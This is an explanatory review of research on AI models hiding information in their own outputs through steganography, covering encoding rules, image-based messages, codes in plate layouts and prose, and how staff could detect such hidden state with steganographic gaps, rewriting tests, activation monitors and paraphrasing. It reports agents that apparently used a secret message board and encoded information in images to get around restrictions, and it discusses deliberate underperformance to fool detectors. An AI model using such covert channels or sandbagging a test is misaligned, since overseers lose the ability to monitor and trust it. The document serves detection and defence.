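Most tests count a success only if one model writes a message and another recovers it, so they can't show whether a failure came from the writing or the reading. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the two steps separately. Three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each wrote 400 answers under each of six encoding rules, 7,200 in all. Each model then tried to read its own messages, while ordinary software checked whether each message was recoverable from the text.

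In 168 cases, the software recovered a message that the model had missed. A model's failure to find a message therefore doesn't prove that the text contains none. This matters for records that a laboratory keeps for years, because a better model could later read entries that the original one could not.

The experiment also produced evidence that copies of a model can share conventions nobody gave them. The rules specified how to turn a message into symbols, but not always how the symbols should appear in the text. Gemini often encoded them in the lengths or first letters of words. The software found patterns that the rules hadn't specified in 675 of Gemini's 2,400 answers, but in only 23 of Claude's and eight of GPT-5.4-mini's. The researchers ran the same procedures on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and got no matches.

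All three models then tried to read 158 answers that used one of these patterns, 153 of which Gemini had written. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude one. Gemini seems to fill in the missing details of a rule the same way when it reads as when it writes, and a memoryless model would need to do this to leave messages for itself.

The other models failed for different reasons. On 72 of Gemini's answers, Claude recovered five messages with the original instructions and 57 after Tailor and colleagues explained how to extract the symbols. Claude had failed mainly because it didn't know the convention. GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 16 messages to 30, so it also had trouble applying the method.

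A model can give the right message without following the code. The researchers edited 58 texts so that the hidden message differed by one character, for example "ne" instead of "me". Gemini still gave the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It probably corrected the altered words to familiar ones. This would protect an English message from small errors in the record, but it wouldn't protect a layout number, because 7,215 looks just as plausible as 7,214.

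### Newer models without an agreed code

*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a model could communicate with a new session of itself when nobody had specified a code. Claude Fable 5.1 draws pictures by writing a file that sets the position, size and colour of every shape. The researchers gave it 50 short messages and asked it to hide each one in an ordinary-looking image. A new session then saw only the finished picture, without the file or any description of the code.

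Dellinger (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* that the new session recovered 39 of the 50 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 from the same images. Fable's choices were quite uniform. Kezin and colleagues found that 33 of the images used the heights of similar objects to represent letters, and 23 of those showed a city skyline at night.

A picture with dozens of adjustable shapes resembles a plate layout more closely than a paragraph does. One image carried a message of 40 characters, including spaces. With 27 possible symbols per character, that is at most 190 bits, though the real information content is much lower because English is predictable. One plate layout can hold at most 315 bits.

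GPT-6 Astra, a model from another company, read Fable's messages at least as well as Fable did, which also complicates the idea that a hidden code depends on shared weights. Many of these codes must have been obvious to any capable reader that looked for them. That would help the laboratory's staff decode the messages as much as it would help a later instance.

However, the readers knew to look for a message, and they could use programming tools to analyse the images. Dellinger describes a user who had to give both models quite leading prompts before they found the message in one of the published pictures. An instance that reads six plates of enzyme data to plan the seventh has no such prompt, so it would have to look for a message out of habit or because its own reasoning led it to.

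Among these evaluations, only the image test used frontier models from the second half of 2026. Salem and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.2, *NEST* included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and Schulz and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Tailor and colleagues published in October 2026 but chose smaller models. The failures in these studies are therefore weaker evidence about current models than the successes, especially because reasoning greatly improved state tracking and only the strongest model managed the packing task from a prompt. It would be risky to assume that today's best models still can't hide a calculation in ordinary text.

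### How a laboratory loop differs from the tests

In all of these tests, the researchers asked for the encoding or trained the model to produce it. The results therefore measure an ability that a model may never use. Agents have reportedly passed information along unasked. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently used a secret message board, where one handed its accumulated work to a fresh successor. Dellinger writes that agents in the same incident encoded information in images to get around restrictions. Those agents had tools and shared storage, which a memoryless model in a laboratory loop might not have.

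Explicit requests can also make a model look less capable than it is, because the model may refuse them. Claude models refused so often that Schulz and colleagues left them out of most of their prompting experiments. In *NEST*, GPT-5.2 explicitly refused the instruction in 6 of 644 trials but still produced part of a valid encoding in those trials. Refusals like these are responses to a suspicious request, and there would be no such request if training on whole campaigns had taught a model to use the order of conditions as a signal.

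The tests also used text or pictures, and the model had little to do besides encode the message. A laboratory model would have to design a useful plate and encode a message in it at the same time. The drop from 98 to 18 per cent in Salem and colleagues' content-based code suggests that combining tasks can hurt performance. But the model can finish the science before it assigns the wells, so the two tasks need not interfere with each other as they do in a sentence. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for experimental designs.

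The number of rounds matters most when the laboratory shows the model only the latest entry, because each instance then has to write the state again for the next. If errors are independent and each round requires a fresh judgement like those in the time-bomb test, GPT-5.2's best success rate of 81.1 per cent for one update would fall to 35 per cent after five updates and 2 per cent after 19. For the best fine-tuned model, the figures would be 62 and 16 per cent. A model that only had to copy a state would do much better, since copying caused few of the errors. If the query includes the complete record, the message only has to be written once, because any later instance can read the original entry.

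The tests also leave out measurement noise and human error, since the reader received the text exactly as the model wrote it, apart from deliberate edits. If misplaced samples and clerical mistakes flipped 5 per cent of the bits in a plate layout, a 14-bit number would arrive intact only 49 per cent of the time. Storing three copies of each bit would raise this to 90 per cent.

Software that condenses a model's output before storing it can damage the encoded state more than noise does. *StegoMemory* (Mukhopadhyay and Nair, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. Twelve of them lost more encodings when software wrote their answers into an agent's memory than when a later session read them back.

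Salem and colleagues suggest an experiment that would remove several of these differences. It would train deliberately simple models on tasks that reward passing information between interactions but provide no memory for it, to find the minimal conditions under which implicit memory arises. In the enzyme campaign, a developer could simulate the reaction, show the model only the latest plate and reward whole campaigns that step the temperature up and back down. If shuffling the order of the conditions between rounds then made the campaigns worse, the model would have learned to use that order to store its place in the campaign, without anyone telling it how.

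## How could one tell that a record carries hidden state?

Looking at a record probably won't show whether it carries hidden state, because nobody knows what the same model's records would look like without it. Testing how the record affects its readers is more promising. Hidden state may be present if the record helps the model that wrote it more than it helps an equally able model, or if the next proposal changes when staff alter scientifically unimportant details. Both tests can raise false alarms, and passing them doesn't prove that a record is free of hidden state. The published experiments used reasoning, summaries and other short texts from language models, not laboratory records.

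### Inspecting the record

The classical method compares suspect texts with clean ones. Suppose half the records in a pile contain messages and half don't. A warden who knows exactly how often each kind of record occurs can sort them correctly with a probability of at most

(1 + TV) / 2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event among clean records and among records with messages. Suppose clean plates list their conditions in order A half the time, plates with messages do so 70 per cent of the time, and nothing else differs. TV is then 0.2, and the warden judges a single plate correctly 60 per cent of the time. A hundred plates from the same source would make the difference obvious.

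The hard part is getting clean records. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that collecting clean examples of a language model's reasoning is circular, because the collector must already be able to recognise them. Another model's text is a poor substitute, since ordinary writing differs between models and training methods. The laboratory has the same problem, because running its model again only produces more records written in the model's normal way, including any code it normally uses.

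A language model can also judge whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. This needs no reference collection and costs little to run, and such monitors caught many of the clumsy attempts to hide content in experiments by Zolkowski and colleagues. But it works only if hidden content looks odd. Anwar and colleagues argue that hidden content can look entirely normal, and that odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether it is an attempt at a code. A plate layout would be even harder to judge, since one random arrangement of wells looks much like another.

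Both methods fail against perfectly secure steganography, in which texts with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as texts without them, so TV is zero. Suppose the model ordinarily picks each of eight near-tied plates equally often. To hide a three-bit message, it could flip each bit where a random three-bit key has a 1, then propose the plate with the resulting number. All eight plates remain equally likely whatever the message is. Anwar and colleagues cite a technique that does the same with a language model's choice of words.

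A memoryless model would find it harder to pass a hidden message than two prisoners would, because the later instance needs the key and can get it only from the weights or the record. The laboratory also has the record and can rerun the model on it. If the key and the message both depend only on the record, every rerun would propose the same plate, whereas an honest model would spread its choices over all eight. Repeated choices would be a clue, but an honest model that favours one plate would also produce them. If the model picks the message at random on each run, for example by choosing between two plans, the reruns could look like an honest model's.

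### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar and colleagues instead look for a message's effect on decisions. A hidden message is useful only if it changes what its reader does, so a reader who can decode it should do better at some task than an equally able reader who can't. They call the first reader the Receiver and the second the Sentinel. In the laboratory, the Receiver is a later instance of the model and the Sentinel is a different model used for comparison.

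Let Z be the record, X the other information that both readers get, and Y the fact they have to work out. For each reader, U(X) is the best average score it can achieve from X alone, and U(X, Z) is the best it can achieve with the record as well. The record's usable information for that reader is

I = U(X, Z) − U(X).

Encryption shows why this differs from information in the ordinary sense. An encrypted text still contains everything the original did, but a reader without the key can't use it. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' gains,

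Δ = I_receiver − I_comparison,

and the normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_comparison / I_receiver.

Suppose the laboratory runs simulated enzyme campaigns, each using one of five enzyme stocks. The query in round 7 gives the name of the stock, but later queries don't. After round 12, the staff ask both readers which stock it was. Without the record, each can only guess the most common stock, which is right 40 per cent of the time. The record raises the model's accuracy to 70 per cent and the comparison reader's to 50 per cent. The gains are 30 and 10 points, so the gap is 20 points and the normalised gap is 20/30, or 0.67. Two thirds of the record's useful information about the stock was available to the model but not to the comparison reader. With 100 campaigns, the standard error of the gap would be about 7 points, so the gap would be unlikely to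 be due to chance.

The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task, so a single bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision. Information that is irrelevant to the task produces no gap, however long the message. The gap can also expose a perfectly secure code, because it doesn't depend on the record looking unusual.

### What the gap detected in experiments

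Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on the coin-flip task that Skaf and colleagues had used. One version reasoned in plain words, one replaced "heads" and "tails" with two code words, and one used four code words. Each version then tried to predict the coin's final state from another version's reasoning. For the four-word code, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the comparison reader knew no code and 0.29 when it knew two of the four words. For the two-word code, the gap was 0.70 when the reader knew neither word. The reader lacked two words in both the 0.29 and 0.70 cases, so the number of unknown words is a poor guide to how much a reader will miss. When the same version played both roles, the gap was about zero.

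A test with loan applications is closer to laboratory records because it hid information in incidental features. The applicant's nationality determined the right decision, and the researchers trained models to encode it in summaries that never mentioned nationality. The six codes included the case of the headings, the type of list, and a consistent choice between "employment" and "job". A reader without the code could reach about 70 per cent accuracy from the applicant's finances. Models that knew the code made no errors, and their lead over readers without it was between 27 and 52 points for every code.

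Part of the largest gap was spurious. The comparison reader did no better than chance on the summaries with coded headings because they were long and hesitant, and it had learned from short bulleted ones. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8 to 65.2 per cent and the gap fell from 52 to about 35 points. In the coin task, having the comparison reader reason longer also reduced the gap, partly because it worked out what the code words meant. A laboratory that gives its comparison reader too little time to reason or a poor prompt will therefore wrongly conclude that the records contain hidden messages.

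The gap can also fail to reveal a working code. In another loan experiment, a model learned to write warmly about applicants it should accept and coldly about those it should reject. Both the trained model and an untrained comparison reader made the right decision about 88 per cent of the time, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues don't count this as steganography, because any capable reader can use the tone to decide.

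For a laboratory, a signal that the comparison reader can also read would still be memory, but it would not produce a positive gap. GPT-6 Astra, for example, read five more of the 50 messages in Claude Fable 5.1's pictures than Fable itself did. With Astra as the comparison reader, the gap between Fable's score and Astra's is minus 10 points, even though nearly every picture contained a message that some model could read. A gap near zero therefore means only that the comparison reader can use whatever the model can use. The staff would still have to ask the comparison reader what it found.

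### Choosing the comparison reader

A comparison reader that is weaker than the model can produce a gap when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability and Z is Y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A reader that answers 1 whenever Z is above one half, and 0 otherwise, is right 69 per cent of the time. A reader that can only answer 1 is right half the time, so there is a gap of 19 points even though there is no hidden message. In the enzyme campaign, a comparison model that is bad at analysing noisy readings would cause the same false alarm.

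A comparison reader that knows the code leads to the opposite error, in which hidden state goes undetected. Another copy of the laboratory's model would be useless because it has the same weights and would read any code as well as the receiver does, so the gap would be zero however much the record concealed. A related model may also be a poor choice. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, comparison readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than readers based on GPT-5, perhaps because related models share some habits.

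The best comparison readers are therefore strong models from other developers, and it helps to use several. If the gap persists as the readers become more capable, a difference in ability is less likely to explain it. Another check is to explain a suspected code to the comparison reader, as Tailor and colleagues did when Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't read Gemini's messages. If the explanation closes most of the gap, the reader had trouble because it didn't know the code, rather than because it was less capable.

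The receiver might also underperform on purpose to close the gap. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than in most tests, because a model that simply ignored the record would attract attention. To go unnoticed, the receiver would have to match the comparison reader's score, and the staff can keep that reader's identity secret.

A more basic limit is that the gap only reveals hidden state relevant to the question asked. If the staff ask about the enzyme stock and the hidden state concerns the direction of the temperature sweep, the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message leaves the gap at zero on all of them and can still be useful for a question that isn't on the list. Longer lists leave fewer such messages.

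### Rewriting the record

The laboratory can avoid choosing a question by testing whether incidental details affect the model's next proposal. Salem and colleagues suggest similar causal interventions, such as replacing part of an input with another model's text and measuring how behaviour changes. In the laboratory loop, the test needs three queries for each record.

The staff run the model twice on the original record and note whether its decision changes. Some decisions will differ by chance because the model samples its output. The staff then make a copy with the same conditions and readings, but list the conditions in a new random order, move the replicates to different wells and have another model reword the justifications. They run the model on this copy. If the decision changes more often with the rewritten copy than on a plain rerun, something in the altered details affects it.

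The staff have to decide in advance what counts as a different proposal. Two proposals almost never match in every well and word, so a literal comparison would count nearly all of them as different. It is better to compare whether the next plate raises or lowers the temperature, or which factor it varies. Rewriting the record must also preserve the scientific evidence in it. If wells at the edge of a plate dry out faster, their positions help explain the readings, so the staff should swap only wells that behave alike.

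Suppose the decision changes in 5 per cent of reruns and 15 per cent of rewritten records. To detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference, each arm of the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

records. Here that is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.0475) / 0.01, or about 140. A smaller effect is much harder to find, and telling 7 per cent from 5 per cent takes about 2,200 records per arm.

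One campaign produces only 19 records that a later instance reads, and they overlap so much that they hardly count as separate evidence. The staff would do better to simulate many short campaigns with different enzymes. They don't need real plates, because the test ends when the model returns its proposal. Repeating the test doesn't alert a memoryless model, but the model might still recognise an artificial record.

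### Telling a code from sensitivity to wording

A positive result doesn't show that the model left itself a message, because language models often respond to differences in order and phrasing that shouldn't matter. The model that tended to pick the first option in a shuffled list is an example. Shuffling the conditions in any record might change 15 per cent of decisions, whoever wrote it.

To check for this, the staff can apply the same rewriting to records that keep the original conditions and readings but take their order, layout and justifications from another model with similarly tidy habits. If the rewriting also changes 15 per cent of decisions there, ordinary sensitivity explains the result. If it changes only 6 per cent, the model is responding to something specific to its own records.

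Testing writing and reading separately is more informative. In the earlier model of the temperature sweep, *a* measured how strongly the direction affected the order of the conditions, and *c* measured how strongly that order affected the next instance's guess. To estimate *a*, the staff can state the direction in the query and count how often the model uses order A when temperatures are rising and when they are falling. To estimate *c*, they can leave the direction out, put order A or order B into the latest entry at random, and count how often the next plate is hotter. A working code needs both effects, and the order used more often when temperatures are rising must also make a hotter next plate more likely. A harmless layout habit would produce only the effect measured by *a*, while sensitivity to wording would produce only the one measured by *c*.

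Separate tests also need far less data. If *a* and *c* are both 0.1, each test compares a rate of 60 per cent with one of 40 per cent, which takes about 94 records per arm. Together, the two effects make the later instance guess correctly 52 per cent of the time instead of 50, and detecting that directly would take about 4,900 records.

This works only if the staff know which feature to examine. They could try many, but 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level give one false alarm on average even if the model has no code, so they would need to confirm any promising feature on fresh records. The rewriting test is useful before such a search because it alters many features at once and shows whether the search is worthwhile.

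None of these tests covers messages in the choice among near-tied plates, because rewriting keeps the tested conditions.

### State that depends on several rounds

A test of individual records can miss accumulated state, such as Salem and colleagues' time bomb, which acts only when all eight of its bits are 1. If the bits in the test records are set at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, one record in 256 will set it off on average. A test with 140 records has a 58 per cent chance of including no such record. Even if it includes one, a single changed decision will be hard to notice. Salem and colleagues recommend repeating tests after deployment, because developers probably can't reproduce the necessary history beforehand.

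Information can also be split so that no part of it is useful alone. Suppose the order in round 3 records a random bit, and the order in round 5 records whether that bit matches a secret one. Each order alone is as random as a fair coin toss, but together they give the secret bit. Anwar and colleagues use this construction to prove that a record can have no steganographic gap in one context and a positive gap when the reader gets one more piece of information. They warn that anything present in real use but missing from the test could activate a message, including the model's belief about whether it is being evaluated.

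Redundant copies can hide state from a test that rewrites one entry at a time. If the model stores a bit in rounds 3, 4 and 5 and takes the majority, rewriting any one of those entries changes nothing. A laboratory should therefore show the model the complete record it would see in practice and rewrite every entry at once. If that has an effect, the staff can restore half the entries at a time to find out which ones matter.

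Even rewriting the whole record won't reveal state that affects only later proposals. A note about which plate to run in round 16 might have no effect on the proposal for round 8. Anwar and colleagues consider this the main security weakness of their method, which can detect only effects that appear during the test. The remedy is to run simulated campaigns to the end.

### Feeding outputs back as inputs

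In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (August 2026) run a model in a loop of this kind. They start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and use each answer as the whole of the next query. The model keeps no history between steps, so only its output carries information forward. They expected the text to drift toward the model's fine-tuning data and eventually trigger any backdoor in that data.

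They planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran each model from 20 starting prompts for up to ten steps. The loop reached a backdoor in only 23 of the 120 runs, but those runs covered five of the six models, and a tester needs only one success per model. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The loop also raised two false alarms on clean models, where the conversation had drifted into suspicious vocabulary. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and still exposed backdoors in the same five models.

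These backdoors were unusually easy for drifting text to reach, because they made up 80 per cent of the fine-tuning examples and most of those concerned a single type of attack. The detector could also look for known signs of malicious output, whereas a code in the order of 12 conditions has no telltale words. A model that never received backdoor training would also have no such data to drift toward. The experiment supports testing models in a loop, but it provides little evidence of how often a loop would reveal hidden state.

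A laboratory could compare whole simulated campaigns instead of looking for suspicious words. In one arm, the model gets every record back intact, while in the other, software shuffles the incidental details after each round. If shuffling lowers the share of campaigns that find the best enzyme conditions, the model was relying on those details, even if it gathered the information over several rounds or used it late. Distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one would take about 385 campaigns per arm, or roughly 15,000 queries in total at 20 rounds per campaign. The test also needs controls for sensitivity to wording, since a model may work better with tidy records.

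### Reading the model's internal activity

If the laboratory has access to the model's activations, it can also check them for signs that the model has decoded something while reading. Suppose the visible science doesn't reveal whether temperatures are rising. The staff could train a small classifier to recognise the trend from the model's activations on queries that state it openly, then apply the classifier to ordinary records. If it detects "rising" with the original order of conditions but not after shuffling, the model has probably read the direction from the order. Unlike the tests of behaviour, this method could detect the information before it affects any proposal.

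The classifier can only look for a fact that someone already suspects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a more open-ended tool. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. The team used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being evaluated, but its output didn't mention this. Applied to a laboratory model, the tool might produce a description such as "the sweep is on its way down" even when nothing in the record's plain meaning supports it.

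The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. A similar arrangement led CycleGAN to hide details in its maps. In principle, the two copies could pass information through the wording of a description without stating it, so a reader might miss part of what the activation contains. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods.

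Simpler tools examine individual neurons, the small computing units inside a network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A laboratory could try this if it suspected that fine-tuning had introduced a code. If the code came from the model's original training, the laboratory would have no version without the code to compare it with.

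In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. If this continues, a model could decode a record without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. Lindsey says this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Because these monitors still need that work, a laboratory could use them to pick out suspicious records for the rewriting test, but it shouldn't conclude that a record is clean because a monitor doesn't flag it.

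## How much hidden information survives paraphrasing?

Paraphrasing removes most of the information a model hides in a text's wording but little of what it hides in the content. In the first experiments to measure this defence against language models, at most about 3 bits per kilobyte survived. In later experiments, some content-based codes survived rewording 95 to 100 per cent of the time. In the enzyme campaign, paraphrasing is also limited to the prose, which accounts for about 10 of the roughly 440 bits that each proposal could hide.

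### Wording and meaning

A paraphraser is a model that rewords a text while keeping its meaning. Suppose the laboratory's model writes "activity fell sharply above 60 degrees" when temperatures are rising and "the enzyme slowed markedly above 60 degrees" when they are falling. A paraphraser that works only from the meaning would treat both sentences the same way, so the later instance couldn't tell which one the model wrote. But if the model mentions the drop in activity in one case and the scatter among replicates in the other, a faithful paraphraser has to preserve the difference.

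Let *T* be the text and *M* its meaning. Since the text determines the meaning, its uncertainty in bits splits into two parts:

H(*T*) = H(*M*) + H(*T* | *M*).

If the model could equally well make any of 8 remarks and phrase each in 64 ways, the text can hold 3 bits in its meaning and 6 in its wording. A perfect paraphraser removes the 6 bits in the wording, so only the 3 bits in the meaning survive.

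Watermarks are hidden marks that identify machine-written text. *AliMark* (2026) describes a family of methods that put the mark in the meaning of sentences so that it survives paraphrasing.

### How to measure what gets through

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) introduced the standard test of whether paraphrasing removes hidden messages from model output. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewords the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the bits. Another model scores the answer's quality before and after the rewording, because a code that makes the answers much worse would probably not survive training, and a paraphraser that does so would be of little use.

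Roger and Greenblatt showed that GPT-3.5 can be trained to use a simple code, but to test paraphrasing they wrote programs that could call language models, run many steps and share settings with the decoder in advance. They expected these programs to hide information at least as well as current models could alone, which would make the results a cautious estimate. Two of their schemes adapted watermarks that shift word probabilities. The other four used prompts, for example to make the model begin with one of 16 opening sentences.

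The paraphraser was usually a weaker model than the encoder, with GPT-3.5 rewording GPT-4's answers. A paraphraser that can read a hidden message might preserve it, so Roger and Greenblatt wanted one too weak to read it. This rules out using another copy of the laboratory's own model as the paraphraser. A weaker model can still preserve the quality of an answer, since rewording an answer is often easier than producing it. On mathematics questions, the reworded answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, but on a more varied set of instructions, rewording lowered performance by 8 per cent.

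To estimate capacity, they assumed that an *n*-bit message arrives intact with frequency *f* and is otherwise completely scrambled:

C = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)).

If a 4-bit message arrives intact half the time, the capacity is about 1 bit. If it arrives intact one time in 16, the rate expected from guessing, the capacity is zero. The formula treats partly correct messages as entirely wrong, so it can underestimate the capacity, but two other estimation methods led to similar conclusions.

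Several schemes hid multiple bits per answer before paraphrasing. Afterwards, the capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, which is the basis for the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. More than 1 bit per answer survived paraphrasing only in the schemes that damaged the answers most.

This result depends on two conditions besides a weaker paraphraser. The paraphraser must be given the question and keep only the information that helps answer it. Someone also has to penalise abnormal text, because a paraphraser may be unable to distinguish invented acronyms from real ones, in which case it will copy both.

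Roger and Greenblatt explain why the penalty matters. If the paraphraser and the decoder each notice an *n*-bit message independently with probability *q*, the capacity is roughly *nq*(1 − *q*), because the message gets through only when the decoder notices it and the paraphraser doesn't. For a 30-bit message, that is 7.5 bits when *q* is 50 per cent and 2.7 bits when *q* is 90 per cent. Even with the penalty, an encoder that checked its own answers and replaced the suspicious ones got an average of 2 bits through.

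### What 3 bits per kilobyte allows

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a record with 50 kilobytes of prose could carry 150 hidden bits after paraphrasing. That is enough for ten of the 14-bit numbers that identify a plate layout. The enzyme campaign has less prose. If each justification is 450 characters long, the 19 that a later instance can read total about 8.6 kilobytes and could carry about 26 bits.

Roger and Greenblatt conclude that such a low rate makes hidden reasoning mostly useless, since a model that reasons in a hidden code has to pass itself many intermediate results. Memory can require less information. For example, the direction of a temperature sweep takes only one bit, which fits in a third of a kilobyte of text.

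The average can also hide an occasional complete success. By the paper's formula, a 30-bit message that arrives intact in one answer out of 15 counts as only 1.6 bits per answer. If the model repeated the message in 19 justifications, and each copy independently had the same one-in-15 chance of arriving intact, at least one would survive 73 per cent of the time. The later instance of the model would still have to identify the intact copy.

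The 3-bit figure is an upper bound only for the schemes Roger and Greenblatt tested, which they describe as quite simple. They warn that a model with long reinforcement training might discover better ones. They also tested only general instructions and mathematics questions, and expect scientific papers and computer code might be harder to paraphrase.

Research on watermarks suggests that trained codes can do better. In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained two models to write in subtly different ways and a third, the decoder, to tell their outputs apart. Before any further rewording, a passage of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) carried 5.6 bits on average, and the decoder read 95.6 per cent of them correctly. At about four characters per token, and allowing for the errors, that is roughly 8 bits per kilobyte. They report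 that the code is robust to sentence paraphrasing. If even half the information survived, the rate would exceed Roger and Greenblatt's figure.

### Codes in the content

Salem and colleagues tried two defences against their hidden memory, deleting non-printing characters and paraphrasing. Both completely removed the invisible code. Their other code stores eight bits in the examples an answer gives, using the number of examples, the industry of the first one and the pattern of successes and failures among them. Deleting special characters had no effect on this code because it doesn't use any, and paraphrasing only reduced the share of answers with all three features correct from 98 to 95 per cent.

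By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, the reworded answers still carried about 7.3 bits each. The rate per kilobyte may not be much higher than theirs, because an answer with up to eight examples can be long. The more important difference is that rewording removed almost none of the hidden information.

Writing this code was the harder step. When GPT-5.2 had to work out the bits from the query itself, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time, which amounts to about 0.8 bits per answer even without a paraphraser.

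In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid information in patterns of reasoning instead of examples. They had a model rewrite each step of a solution so that it either did or didn't show a certain behaviour, such as warning how the approach might fail. Each step held one bit, so a solution held 4.4 to 6.4 bits on average. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with keywords associated with the behaviour.

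The table shows the percentage of complete messages that the decoder recovered on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The last column is for a paraphraser given a description of the behaviour and instructions to remove it.

| Model | Keywords, ordinary paraphrasing | Behaviour, ordinary paraphrasing | Behaviour, targeted paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90 | 99 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 92 | 20 |
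| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 76 | 89 | 20 |

The keywords survived surprisingly often, probably because a phrase such as "let's check" also signals that a check follows, and a faithful paraphrase keeps that meaning. For some models, the advantage of behaviour over keywords was larger on mathematics problems. With GPT-OSS-120B, the decoder recovered 54 per cent of messages carried by behaviour and 18 per cent of those carried by keywords.

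Targeted paraphrasing removed much of the hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives about 4 bits per solution after ordinary paraphrasing and between 0.2 and 0.9 bits after targeted paraphrasing. Some information still survived, since more messages were recovered than the roughly 5 per cent expected from guessing.

Zhou and May tested this defence only on their strongest code, with one set of questions. Other behaviours were much less reliable even against an ordinary paraphraser. With MiMo on the same questions, the decoder recovered 33 per cent of messages based on checking results and 16 per cent of those based on naming constraints. Zhou and May also didn't test whether a monitor would find the altered reasoning suspicious.

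Recovery depended heavily on the paraphraser. When Zhou and May replaced each model's own paraphrasing with MiMo's on the mathematics problems, recovery rose by 29 percentage points for Qwen's messages and fell by 38 points for DeepSeek's. A laboratory therefore can't rely on figures published for another paraphraser and would have to measure recovery with its own.

### Rewriting more aggressively

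A paraphraser can change a text more thoroughly, but then it risks changing the facts. Anwar and colleagues measured both effects with their six codes for loan summaries, each of which hides one bit, the applicant's nationality. They compared a mild paraphraser, instructed to keep all details, with an aggressive one, instructed to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning.

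The trained decoder made no errors on the original summaries. The table shows the percentage of decisions it got right after the summaries were reworded. Guessing would get about 50% right.

| What carries the code | Mild paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Upper- or lower-case headings | 100 | 61 |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96 | 74 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84 | 38 |
| Active or passive voice | 50 | 52 |
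| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100 | 95 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 100 | 100 |

The mild paraphraser eliminated only one of the six codes. The aggressive one weakened all four codes in formatting and wording, but hardly affected the two in content. A single hidden bit can therefore survive paraphrasing almost every time. This is consistent with the limit of 3 bits per kilobyte, because one bit exceeds that limit only if the summary is shorter than a third of a kilobyte.

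A model compared 600 summaries with their reworded versions and judged that the aggressive paraphraser had damaged the content in 16 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for the mild one. For example, "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", and annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount.

These errors affected decisions. On 2,000 summaries without code, aggressive rewording raised accuracy on applicants who deserved approval from 71 to 74 per cent and lowered it on those who deserved rejection from 67 to 59 per cent. The reworded summaries were vaguer and left out some of the high expenses and negative cash flows that justified rejection.

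Anwar and colleagues planted these codes by training, and they acknowledge that codes arising on their own might be less clear-cut and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for interpretation than a two-sentence note about a plate would.

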